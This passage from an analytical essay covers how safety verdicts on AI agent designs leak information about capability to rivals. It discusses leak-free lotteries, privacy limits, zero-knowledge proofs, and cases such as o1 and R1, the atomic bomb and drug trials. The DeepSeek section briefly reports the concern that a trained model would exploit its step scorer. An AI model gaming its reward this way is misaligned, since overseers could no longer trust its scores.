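A similar trick works for continuous scores. Rassouli and Gündüz consider two correlated quantities, one useful and one private, that jointly follow a bell curve. A sender who sees only the useful quantity can't release any information about it without leaking some about the private one. A sender who sees both can subtract the part of the useful quantity that the private one predicts and publish the remainder. If safety is the useful quantity and capability the private one, the remainder would be how much safer a design is than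 its capability predicts. With a correlation of 0.5, publishing it gives 1 bit of information about the safety score and none about capability.

### How close is this to a conditional verdict?

All three messages seem to include an answer to "if this worked, would it cause harm?" The answer is correct for a design that works, but the sender makes it up for a design that fails. Only the lottery distinguishes the 400 harmless failures that get "safe either way" from the 360 that get "safe only if it fails".

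An honest conditional verdict would come from studying the design. It would be more useful to someone hoping to repair a failing design, but it can leak information about whether the design works. It leaks nothing only if the share of designs that would be safe if they worked is the same among working and failing designs. The lottery forces those shares to be equal.

An honest institution could avoid publishing made-up answers by using labels that make no claim about failing designs. It would replace "safe either way" with "approved" and every other verdict with "not approved". Half of the working designs and half of the failing ones would be approved, so the leak is still zero. Every working design gets the right answer, because the 100 approved are the 100 that are safe. All the mistakes are among the failing designs, 360 of which are harmless but not approved.

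Approval seems more useful to a designer than its 0.157 bits about S suggest. The measure also counts recognising that a useless design is harmless, which a designer probably wouldn't pay for. The number of bits also seemed to be a bad guide for the "doubtful" and "clear-cut" designs, although there it overstated usefulness.

The same method removes the leak that remained in the example of ambitious and restricted designs. In that example, 28% of the working designs are safe, and 63% of the failing ones would have been safe if they had worked. The sender approves every safe working design and, at random, 44% of the failing designs that would have been safe. It therefore approves 28% of all working designs and 28% of all failing ones. A designer can rely on approval because every approved design would be safe if it worked. The sender doesn't approve more than half of the failing designs that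 would have been safe, but this matters only if someone could have made them work.

This is the most promising answer to the section's question, but it requires the sender to know which designs work. Somebody must therefore ask the predictor, and the answers are what a rival would want to steal. The predictor would return a probability instead of a yes or no, which would also be valuable to a rival, but the lemma can hide that too. If the predictor sorts designs into ten levels by how likely they are to work, the sender needs at most eleven messages to keep the level secret. But each level needs its own reliable figure for how often its designs are safe.

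### What readers already know

To guarantee zero leak, Calmon and colleagues assume that the sender and the reader both know the true joint distribution of the two variables, that the reader has no other information about the secret, and that the sender releases information only once. None of these assumptions seems likely to hold for a verdict on a commercially important design.

The scheme depends on the sender knowing the joint distribution of safety and capability. The sender chose its lottery on the belief that 50% of working designs are safe. If the true figure is 70%, then "safe either way" goes to 70% of working designs and only 50% of failing ones. Readers who know this raise their estimate that the design works from 20% to 26% when they hear that verdict, and lower it to 13% when they hear anything else. The leak is about 0.02 bits, an eighth of what the plain verdict leaked in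 the original example. So a fairly large error in the sender's figures ends perfect privacy but reveals little about capability. Nobody has data on 1,000 superintelligent agents from which to get these figures right.

Readers may also disagree with each other. Someone who wrongly believes the 70% figure will make the same updates, even though the message contains no real evidence about capability. The sender can match its lottery to one set of beliefs, but not to everyone's.

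A bigger problem arises when the message is combined with other information. Suppose a rival hears "safe only if it fails", which on its own reveals nothing about capability. If a regulator then lists the same design as unsafe, the rival knows for certain that it works. The regulator's announcement alone would have raised the rival's estimate of that probability only to 71%. Someone who has both the leak-free message and the plain verdict learns 0.325 bits about capability, 0.17 bits more than from the plain verdict alone.

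Statistical databases present the same obstacle. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that such a database should reveal nothing about an individual that someone couldn't learn without it. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal. The main reason is that, whatever the database reveals, some reader may have side information that combines with it to disclose something about an individual. The paper also finds that a variant of the result threatens people whose data isn't in the database. Similarly, a rival might notice that every approved design shares some feature, and draw conclusions about a design that nobody submitted.

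Dwork and Naor use the result to argue for a weaker goal, *differential privacy*, which requires published answers to be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. This works well for averages over many people, because no single person affects them much. It doesn't help with a verdict on a single design, because a verdict that would be almost the same for any design would be useless to the person who asked for it.

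The impossibility result rules out a promise that a message will leak nothing to any possible reader, though some readers may still be unable to decode some messages. A sender who knows roughly what rivals have seen can still estimate the leak to them. The sender can also avoid obvious mistakes, such as issuing a leak-free message about a design whose plain verdict will be public anyway.

### Many questions

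A designer will rarely ask for only one verdict. If the first draft fails review, the designer may submit a second with a new safeguard, then a third that uses a different training method. Each draft gets its own verdict, and the information these verdicts leak about capability adds up.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, study this for language models that must not help people learn something dangerous. They define the *impermissible information leakage* of a set of answers as

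p_after × log(p_after / p_before),

where the two probabilities are a reader's belief in the forbidden conclusion after and before seeing the answers. The factor in front gives more weight to conclusions that the reader ends up believing. A rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although the belief grows ninefold in both cases.

If the forbidden conclusion is "this design works", the plain verdict in the table of 1,000 scores 0.105 bits on average, compared with 0.155 bits of mutual information. The first figure is lower because Glukhov and colleagues deliberately don't count increased confidence in permitted conclusions, such as "this design fails". That makes sense for weapons recipes, but it probably undercounts what a verdict on an AI design reveals, because a rival also benefits from learning which designs to skip.

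Their bound applies to a sender who keeps the expected leakage of each answer below a limit ε for every reader and question it must guard against. After k answers, the total leakage is at most k × ε, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. This term can be large. The leak-free message and the plain verdict leak 0 and 0.155 bits separately but 0.325 bits together, and the extra 0.17 bits come entirely from the dependence between them.

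Even without that term, a hundred related questions at 0.01 bits per answer could leak up to 1 bit. A rival who starts out 20% confident that a design works has only 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it, so by then the bound no longer guarantees any protection. This is a worst case. A hundred questions about unrelated designs would spread the leak over a hundred different secrets, but successive drafts of one design share most of their secrets.

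To stay below the limit, ε, Glukhov and colleagues suggest giving the real answer only some of the time and an empty one otherwise. The chance of a real answer is ε divided by the most an unprotected answer could leak. If that maximum were 0.155 bits and the limit 0.01, the designer would get a verdict about one time in fifteen. Usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion.

They also prove a more general limit, adapted from earlier work by Zamani. Roughly, a safe mechanism can be very useful only if what the sender has to hide doesn't already settle what honest users want to know. For the 1,000 designs, the corresponding bound from Zamani and colleagues is 0.429 bits of information about safety, plus whatever leak the sender allows. Those 0.429 bits are the uncertainty about safety that remains for someone who already knows whether the design works.

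Repeated questions are a problem for the lottery too. A design that works and is safe gets "safe either way" every time, while a harmless failure gets it only about half the time. If the sender drew new lots for each request, a reader who heard "safe either way" three times in a row would raise their estimate of the chance that the design works from 20% to 47%. To prevent this, the sender has to draw once for each design and keep the result. The sender also has to use judgment to decide when a revised design counts as a new one, because no theorem settles that.

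### Why a zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this

Cryptographers have a tool that sounds made for this problem. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

The usual illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but doesn't know which is red.

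Under the formal definition, anyone who assumes the statement is true could write a convincing fake record of the whole exchange without help from the person proving it. The exchange therefore can't reveal anything beyond the truth of the statement. But the friend does learn that the statement is true, so if the secret had been whether the balls differ, the proof would have revealed it.

A company could, at least in principle, use such a proof to show that the predictor classified a certain design as "safe" without revealing the design or the reasons for the verdict. But a rival who accepts the proof still learns the verdict, and infers as much about the design's capability from it as if the company had published the verdict without a proof. Cryptography can't prevent this, because the inference relies on the correlation between safety and capability.

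A zero-knowledge proof could still be useful alongside the lottery, because readers who hear "approved" cannot check that the sender followed its published rule, and a company might be tempted to approve its own designs more often than the rule allows. The proof could show that the sender applied the rule to the predictor's actual answers and drew the lots fairly, without revealing the answers or the lots. Readers would then know that the approval is genuine and, if the sender's figures are right, would learn nothing from it about whether the design works.

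## How much does it help a rival to learn that a design works?

In the table of 1,000 designs, one design in five works. A rival who builds and tests designs at random needs five tries on average to find one that works, because the expected number of tries is 1 divided by the chance of success. Of the 140 designs marked "unsafe", 100 work, so a rival who tests only those needs 1.4 tries on average. If each try is a training run that costs $50 million, the verdicts save this rival an average of $180 million.

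A careful developer gains much less. This developer needs a design that works and is also safe, and only 100 of the 1,000 qualify, so a search without verdicts takes ten tries. With verdicts, the developer can skip the unsafe designs and search the other 860, which takes 8.6 tries. The careful developer gains less than the reckless rival because the 760 harmless failures also get the verdict "safe", so only the careful developer has to search through them.

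The advantage disappears in the other example, where making a design safe takes competence and safe designs work more often than unsafe ones:

| | Tries without verdicts | Tries with verdicts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe designs work less often: rival ignores safety | 5.0 | 1.4 | 72% |
| Safe designs work less often: developer needs safety | 10.0 | 8.6 | 14% |
| Safe designs work more often: rival ignores safety | 5.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
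| Safe designs work more often: developer needs safety | 5.6 | 3.2 | 42% |

Counting tries also leaves out the careful developer's main aim, which was to avoid building unsafe designs. In the first example, the developer would build one or two unsafe designs on the way to a safe one without verdicts, and none with accurate verdicts.

The figure of 1.4 tries applies only if the rival hears many verdicts. Only one design in ten is both unsafe and working, so the rival needs roughly ten verdicts for each success. A rival who hears a single "unsafe" can test that design first and go back to random testing if it fails. That takes 1 + 0.29 × 5 = 2.4 tries on average, about half the original search.

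Conditional verdicts help the reckless rival less. With the ambitious and restricted designs, a rival who tests only those that would be unsafe if they worked needs 2.8 tries instead of 4.4. The leak-free lottery saves the rival no tries, because designs are equally likely to work whichever label they get.

These figures assume that a failed try uses as much of a training run as a successful one. If a rival could recognise a failure after the first fifth of a run and stop, the random search would take the equivalent of 4 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.8 full runs, and the search guided by "unsafe" verdicts would take 1.08, so the verdicts would save less than one run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of early prediction in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They showed language models the first 20% of real training runs, with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest of each curve.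 The strongest models did about as well as the best curve-fitting method on smooth curves, and better on noisy ones. But no method reliably identified the runs that would later fail, so for now a rival would probably still have to run many failures to the end.

### Predicting which of two research ideas works better

Nobody has a model that can predict how well a whole agent design will work, but researchers have trained language models on a smaller version of the problem. Given two ideas for reaching the same research goal, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, the model predicts which will score better.

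Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of ideas and their results from conference papers. They compared each pair on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that did better on most of them was the winner. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and every test pair included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Their system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 pairs with a search tool that found and summarised related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs.

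Frontier models of the time without this training scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That may be a little harsh, because they asked every question twice with the ideas in opposite orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. But a model that always chose by some irrelevant feature, such as which idea had the longer name, would score about 50%.

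The comparison with people rests on much less data. Groups of five experts in language processing voted on 45 pairs and got 22 right (48.9%), while the system got 29 (64.4%). Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about, and it got 21 right (63.6%). Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence of real foresight.

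How much would a 77% answer tell a rival? If the two ideas start out equally likely to win, an answer that is right 77% of the time cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to

−(0.77 log₂ 0.77 + 0.23 log₂ 0.23) = 0.78 bits,

so the answer carries about 0.22 bits. At 63.6%, it would carry only 0.05.

Suppose that exactly one of two designs works. A rival who picks at random needs 1.5 tries on average to find it, and one who starts with the design the system prefers needs 1.23. With a perfect prediction, the rival would need 1. But the experiments test whether the system can pick the better of two ideas, while a rival might want to know whether an idea works at all. That is harder to predict, because the better of two ideas can still be useless.

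*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. The researchers built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and trained models with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Training raised the best model's accuracy from about 20% to 77.1%, again counting a pair as correct only if the model chose correctly in both orders. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. When the researchers trained the small model to explain its choice first, its accuracy fell to about 71%.

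The headline figure probably overstates how well the model would forecast new research. Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the model could learn from work published after the ideas it had to judge. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later, their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the same model scored 67.5%, well below the 77% of the system trained for that set. A rival could train a model like this cheaply, but should trust it less the more a design differs from the training examples.

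### What current models can do

By 2026, models without special training did better than chance at related tasks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave models pairs of complete machine-learning programs and a description of the data. The more accurate of the two models they tested picked the better-performing program 61.5% of the time. A prediction takes seconds, while running a program can take up to nine hours. An agent that used the predictions to decide what to run converged six times faster than one that ran everything.

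A larger study, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gain. At each step, its research agent proposed 15 changes, held a knockout tournament between them and ran only the winner. The agent matched its usual 24-hour result in about 15 hours. In separate tests, individual frontier models picked the better of two solutions 65% to 67% of the time. When a model could run small pilot experiments before choosing, accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of computing and 84% with four hours. So a rival can often get a better answer than a language model's guess with far less computing than a full run takes.

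The models are better at predicting whether a change will help than how much. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five current models to predict the effects of 269 ideas on small data-science tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the results. Every model underestimated the large effects, which matter most to a rival searching for a breakthrough.

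These experiments matter for the leak because a rival with a decent predictor of its own learns less from someone else's. Suppose 40% of the designs that the rival's model picks work, which cuts the search from 5 tries to 2.5 on average. If the verdict "unsafe" is as informative as before, it raises the chance that a design works from 40% to 87% and cuts the search to 1.15 tries. The verdict now saves 1.35 tries instead of 3.6. This assumes that the rival's model and the predictor don't rely on the same evidence, and if they do, the verdict saves even less.

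However, the experiments mostly involve improvements on known tasks, which researchers can test in minutes or days. None of them examines whether a new kind of agent will work at all. A far more capable predictor could predict that much better than a rival's model can, in which case its verdicts would keep most of their value to the rival.

### Is knowing that it's possible most of the secret?

People often claim that the main secret of a new technology is that it is possible. One reason to believe this is that knowing a design works saves a rival some tries. A better reason is that a first attempt at a good design often fails because of a bug or a bad setting, and a team that doubts the design may then give up.

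Suppose that half of all first attempts fail even when the design works. A rival who gave the design a 20% chance of working should lower that to 11% after a failed first attempt. A rival who had heard "unsafe" and started at 71% should still give it a 56% chance. The first rival will probably drop the design, and the second will look for the bug.

A verdict can also determine whether a rival starts a project. If an attempt costs $30 million and success is worth $100 million, raising the chance of success from 20% to 71% makes the attempt worthwhile.

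#### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A recent case seems to support the claim. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. Just four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in much the same way and scored about as well. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and R1 averaged 80%.

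But o1's announcement revealed much more than "it works". In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the chain of thought. OpenAI also showed that scores rose steadily with more training and more time to think. Rivals could therefore learn which approach to try and that putting more compute into it would improve results. They could also use a preview version. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relays the view that outsiders could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement, although the exact method remained unknown.

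OpenAI withheld the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Those chains would probably have helped a rival. DeepSeek later trained smaller models on R1's output, and they reasoned better than before.

DeepSeek also already had much of what it needed. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) built on a training algorithm that DeepSeek researchers had published in early 2024, months before o1. The model writes a group of answers to each question, in this case 16, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The researchers applied the algorithm to DeepSeek's own large language model, already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). With no worked solutions from people at this stage, the model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

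That first version's output was hard to read and mixed languages. Producing the finished R1 took several more stages, including training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 further training samples and a second round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement contained none of those details. DeepSeek may have learned some of them indirectly, because Guo and colleagues report that their web data included many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they did not add these on purpose.

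The four-month gap therefore can't measure how much it helps a rival to know that reasoning models work. The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more computing power into an approach it was already pursuing, or DeepSeek might have built its model at about the same time anyway. The case does show that a rival with the right algorithm, a strong base model and skilled staff can catch up quickly without the full recipe.

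#### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the classic example. The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world that the weapon worked. Within a week, the US government released the Smyth Report, physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project. It explained in general terms how the project had separated uranium and made plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb. Readers learned which methods of producing the material had succeeded, as well as that the bomb worked.

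The Soviet Union already knew a great deal of this. It had started its own project during the war, and its spies had reported on the American one. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test its bomb until August 1949, because it first had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. An announcement that the bomb worked could not provide these. Hiroshima did raise the project's priority, and Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

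Britain took longer still, testing its first bomb in October 1952, seven years after Hiroshima. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb, so they knew that it worked and knew a lot about how. Part of the delay was political, since the government didn't decide to build a bomb until 1947, but the first test still came more than five years after that decision.

#### The details left out

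The example of the bomb supports the main objection to the claim, which is that learning that a design works doesn't give a rival the details that take most of the effort. How much this matters depends on when a failure becomes visible.

Suppose a rival can test each design in a month and then needs two years to turn a successful one into a finished agent. If verdicts on which designs work cut the search from 5 tries to 1.4, the project shrinks from 29 months to about 25, a saving of 12%. If each test instead takes a year and finishing takes one more, the same verdicts cut the project from six years to 2.4, a saving of 60%. Learning only that a design works therefore helps a rival most when the only other way to discover a bad design is to build nearly all of it.

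There is also direct evidence that details improve research decisions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to rank proposed changes to the training of a small model. They then repeated the test after giving the models records of earlier experiments, which described each change tried and its measured effect. With the records, the weakest model ranked the proposed changes slightly better than the strongest model did without them. Records from other training projects also helped, though less. A rival would therefore probably gain more from a developer's experimental records than from a few verdicts.

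This makes the leak most useful to a rival who already has nearly everything else. DeepSeek could act on a hint because it had the algorithm and the base model. A company without them could have read the same announcement and been unable to use it. The developer who has seen a summary of the design is in a similar position to DeepSeek. If it has skilled staff and enough computing power, it may lack only a reason to believe the idea will train properly.

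## How much does a rival gain from learning what fails?

Suppose a rival has 100 candidate designs and exactly one works. Finding it by testing them in random order takes 50.5 tries on average. The rival then hears of a *negative result*, a finding that a design, or a whole class of designs, does not work or cannot be made safe. How much this helps depends mostly on how many designs the result covers.

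An answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely answers carry more information. Since 99 of the 100 designs fail, learning that a given design fails provides only log₂(100/99), or about 0.014 bits, and cuts the search to an average of 50 tries. Learning that it works provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and cuts the search to one try.

Suppose the predictor rules out 90 designs because they all rely on a training method that can't work. Ten designs remain. The rival gains log₂(100/10) = 3.3 bits, and the average search falls from 50.5 tries to 5.5. Learning which design works would give the rival twice as many bits but save only 4.5 more tries.

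A rival that already doubted the training method gains less. If it gave the 90 designs only a 10% chance of including the one that works, it would have tested the other ten first and needed 10.5 tries on average. Learning that the 90 fail saves it an average of five tries.

A failure can also count against other designs if they might all fail for the same reason. Suppose a training method has an even chance of being sound. If it is sound, each design that uses it has a 40% chance of working, and otherwise none of them work. So each design starts with a 20% chance of working. After one fails, the chance for each of the others drops to 15%, and after three failures it drops to 7%. If somebody explains that the method was at fault, the chance drops to zero immediately. So an explanation of why a design failed can be worth much more to a rival than knowing that it failed.

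### Why companies hide their dead ends

Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model a race between two firms that can each work on either of two projects. One is a gamble that leads to either a large prize or a dead end. The other is a fallback with a smaller prize that certainly exists. (They call the fallback "safe", meaning only that its payoff is certain.) Both firms start on the gamble, which is worth more on average. Discoveries arrive at random, faster for one firm than for the other, and the first firm to succeed at a project takes the whole prize. Successes are public, but neither firm can see which project its competitor is working on or whether the competitor has hit a dead end.

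A firm that discovers a dead end switches to the fallback and keeps quiet, because its competitor would otherwise switch too and might win the smaller prize. The competitor therefore keeps working on a project that the first firm already knows is worthless.

The silence causes a second kind of waste, because a firm that hears nothing gradually loses confidence in the gamble. Suppose the competitor makes discoveries at an average rate of λ per month. If the gamble is good, the chance of hearing nothing for t months is e^(−λt). If it is a dead end, silence is more likely by a factor of 1 + λt, because the competitor may have found the dead end and switched. Bayes' rule then turns an initial belief μ that the gamble is good into

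μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt).

Akcigit and Liu chose figures to resemble drug development, with μ at 17% and λ at 6.5% a month for the faster firm. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's belief has fallen to about 6%, and it gives up, possibly abandoning a good project. If the firms had shared what they knew, both would have stayed until one of them found out whether the project was good.

In this example, the two firms together spend 14.9 years of research on the gamble for each successful drug, compared with 11 years if they shared their dead ends. Secrecy destroys 12% to 13% of the value they could have created. The loss is still 12% even when the fallback offers a net return of only one dollar, because a firm that has found a dead end gains nothing by announcing it, so a possible loss of even a dollar is enough to keep it quiet.

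Selling the information is difficult because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Akcigit and Liu show that a mediator could solve this by making each firm pay when the other reports a verified dead end. If the fallback has a net return of $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one are enough, and they recover $22 million of lost value. The scheme depends on details that a real mediator wouldn't know, and Akcigit and Liu don't present it as practical.

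A company that learns privately from a predictor that its design won't work is in the same position as the firm at the dead end. It has no further use for the design, but it has a reason to let its rivals keep trying. If the predictor's operator publishes the verdict, the rivals learn what the company would have hidden. In the model, a competitor's wasted years are a loss to society. That assumption makes sense for medicines, but those years may be a benefit if the competitor is trying to build a dangerous agent.

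### What drug companies do when a competitor fails

Drug companies can't hide all their failures, because rules require them to register trials and investors expect to hear the results. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) used these disclosures to measure how companies react to each other's failures. It followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. The study compared how often companies ended projects in the six months or so after a competitor's failure with how often they ended projects of the same age, for the same disease, without such news.

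The reaction depended on what the two projects had in common:

| The failed project shared | Change in the rate of ending projects |
|---|---|
| The disease and the biological mechanism | Up 109% |
| Only the mechanism | Up 17% |
| Only the disease | No clear change |

When a company's drug had only the disease in common with the failed one, the company learned little about its own drug from the news, but it had one fewer competitor. Companies with few competitors became less likely to quit after such news.

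The doubling is from a low base, since companies officially ended only 1.2% of projects in a typical quarter. Even after the most relevant kind of failure, roughly 95% of projects were still officially running half a year later. Companies had abandoned some of these without announcing it. Under a broader definition that tries to count them, the usual rate is 4% a quarter. If that rate also doubled, roughly five projects in six would survive the same half-year.

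Companies were most likely to carry on when they had better evidence of their own. They showed no reaction to phase II failures elsewhere when their own project was in phase III, the stage of larger, later trials. They also reacted much less to a failure in another disease when many other projects were testing the same mechanism, perhaps because they expected more results soon.

In 2018, after Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers also stopped three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. Krieger estimates that learning from competitors' failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending over the whole period. The estimate is rough and can't show whether the companies were right to quit.

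The estimates of 109% and 17% probably don't transfer to AI, but the pattern might. A rival should react most when the failed design resembles its own in both method and purpose, and least when the rival has already run good tests. The costs are also comparable. Estimates for a phase II trial range from $13 million to $80 million, and a large training run can cost that much.

Other differences reduce what a rival gains from learning about an AI failure. Developers don't have to register training runs, so outsiders rarely know what failed. Krieger also wonders how informative failures are when a product combines many technologies, as self-driving cars do. AI agents also combine many technologies. A drug that attacks the wrong mechanism will probably never work, but a failed training run may need only more data or a bug fix. A rival can often repeat a small AI experiment within days, while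 half of all phase II drug trials take more than two and a half years.

### The failures DeepSeek published

AI developers sometimes publish their failures. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper, which explains how DeepSeek built a reasoning model to match OpenAI's o1, also describes two methods that its researchers tried early on and dropped.

One was a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer instead of only the final result. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels could be unreliable, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The researchers also concluded that the model being trained would inevitably learn to exploit the scorer, and that retraining the scorer would take more computing power and complicate training.

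The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped AlphaGo master the board game Go. It explores many possible continuations and uses a second model to rate how promising each one is. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, so the researchers limited how far the search could branch. The model could then get stuck on mediocre answers. They also found it hard to train the second model to rate continuations well enough.

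The R1 paper seems to have had some influence on what other researchers pursued, but nobody seems to have counted the projects they dropped because of it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after R1's release, promised a future post on "the demise" of both methods, but also said that attempts to copy o1 had already been moving away from explicit search. TechTalks' *What is next in reinforcement learning for LLMs?* (2025) reported in December that process reward models had gone out of fashion after R1 but were popular again.

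Work on both methods continued. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (May 2025) described process rewards as a way to overcome the limits of rewarding only final answers. It highlighted PRIME, a system that learns to score steps from final answers alone, so nobody has to label the steps. *DeepSearch* (September 2025) built Monte Carlo tree search into the training of reasoning models.

By December, *ScalePRM* (2025) reported that training with a process reward model beat training on known correct answers, averaging 41.1% against 38% on three sets of mathematics problems. That reward model reasoned about each step before judging it. A version that judged the steps directly reached only 34%, so a rival who tried only the simpler version would have had good reason to agree with DeepSeek.

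DeepSeek's researchers had warned that their failures didn't prove either method incapable of producing a good reasoning model. The reasons they gave for the failures may have been more useful than the bare result, because other researchers could see which problems to solve. People still study those reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a practice question on why R1 avoided process reward models. Part of its answer is that mathematics and code don't need them because a program can check the result. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) includes both failures in its reconstruction of how R1 was developed.

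The paper also contains a less famous negative result. DeepSeek first tried its reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and their scores on a mathematics competition didn't meaningfully improve. Models with 32 billion or more did improve. But in another experiment in the same paper, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved substantially, so a rival who knew only about the failures might have wrongly concluded that the method can't work on small models.

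A published failure in AI often covers only one setup, so it is closer to ruling out 1 design out of 100 than to ruling out 90. Ruling out 90 requires showing that no version of the idea would work. Experiments rarely show that, but a very capable predictor might.

### Can a company own a failure?

Trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work. In the United States, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says the definition could include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

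In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a company that had modified a furnace for recovering carbide from scrap metal sued former employees of the furnace's supplier, accusing them of using what they had learned from the changes. The appeals court saw little point in separating knowledge of what fails from knowledge of what works, because someone who knows what to avoid can often work out what to do instead.

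A company could treat a private verdict that a design does not work as a trade secret and sue an employee who took it to a competitor. The lawsuit might be hard to win, because the competitor would have "used" the secret only by not trying the design. Trade secret law also wouldn't stop a rival from discovering independently that the design fails, and the protection would end once the verdict became public.

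### Three kinds of bad news

In all of DeepSeek's failures, the methods didn't work well enough. A predictor could also report that a design works but is unsafe, or that no design of a certain class can be made safe. People might call all three negative results, but a careful rival and a reckless one would respond to them differently.

| Verdict | Careful rival | Reckless rival |
|---|---|---|
| "Does not work" | Tries another design | Tries another design |
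| "Works but is unsafe" | Adds safeguards or gives it up | Builds it |
| "No design of this class can be made safe" | Leaves the class | May stay in the class |

If only one of 100 designs works, the verdict "works but is unsafe" cuts the reckless rival's search from an average of 50.5 tries to one, so for this rival it is a positive result. The verdict "unsafe" alone reveals less. In the earlier table of 1,000 designs, it left a 29% chance that the design didn't work. The careful rival also gains something from "works but is unsafe", because paying for new safeguards is more worthwhile when the design is known to work.

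A verdict on a whole class of designs mainly helps the careful rival. Suppose only one of 100 designs both works and is safe, and the predictor reports that none of the 90 designs in one class can be made safe. The careful rival can skip those 90, so finding the right design takes 5.5 tries on average instead of 50.5. The reckless rival would accept any design that works, and may still not know which ones do.

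How much the reckless rival learns depends on what exactly the predictor was asked. The table of 1,000 designs, where 20% work, gives three different results for a design in the condemned class:

- If the verdict means that building any design in the class would cause harm, harmless failures can't belong to it. Each design is then one of the 140 unsafe ones, and has a 71% chance of working.
- If it means that no design in the class both works and is safe, a class of useless designs would also qualify. Only the 100 designs that work and are safe are excluded. Of the other 900, 100 work, so the chance falls to 11%.
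- If it means that any design in the class would be unsafe if it worked, the chance stays at 20%, provided that safety and capability are otherwise unrelated.

A newspaper could report all three as "AI designs cannot be made safe". Bengio and colleagues want to ask whether any superintelligent agent can be made safe. An answer to that question would be the broadest verdict of this kind, and it would have the same ambiguity.

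### Steering developers away from danger

Negative results can also prevent harm, because most developers presumably don't want to build something dangerous. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of building a design without knowing it is unsafe, so on average one of them builds it. The predictor's published result then shows them that the design works but is unsafe. If nine of the developers are careful, they drop it. Even if the tenth is reckless and now certain to build it, the average is still one.

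With four careful developers and one reckless one, the announcement looks worse. The average was 0.5 before it and could rise to 1 afterwards. The reckless developer might also build a more harmful version than a careful developer, who would at least have included some safeguards.

The predictor could announce only that the design would be unsafe if it worked. This would give the careful developers the same reason to stop, while the reckless one would learn much less about whether the design is worth building. The drug trials offer some evidence that companies drop projects after bad news, although most carried on. But those companies had to satisfy a regulator before selling anything, so the trials can't show how a developer without that obligation would react to a safety warning.

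Learning that a design won't work can also lead developers to try a more dangerous one. In the earlier example, restricted designs rarely worked and were usually safe when they did, while ambitious ones worked more often and were usually unsafe. If designs that fail do no harm, building a restricted design has a 0.5% chance of causing harm, compared with 32% for an ambitious one. A developer who learns that a restricted design won't work may turn to an ambitious one, even without a favourable prediction about it.

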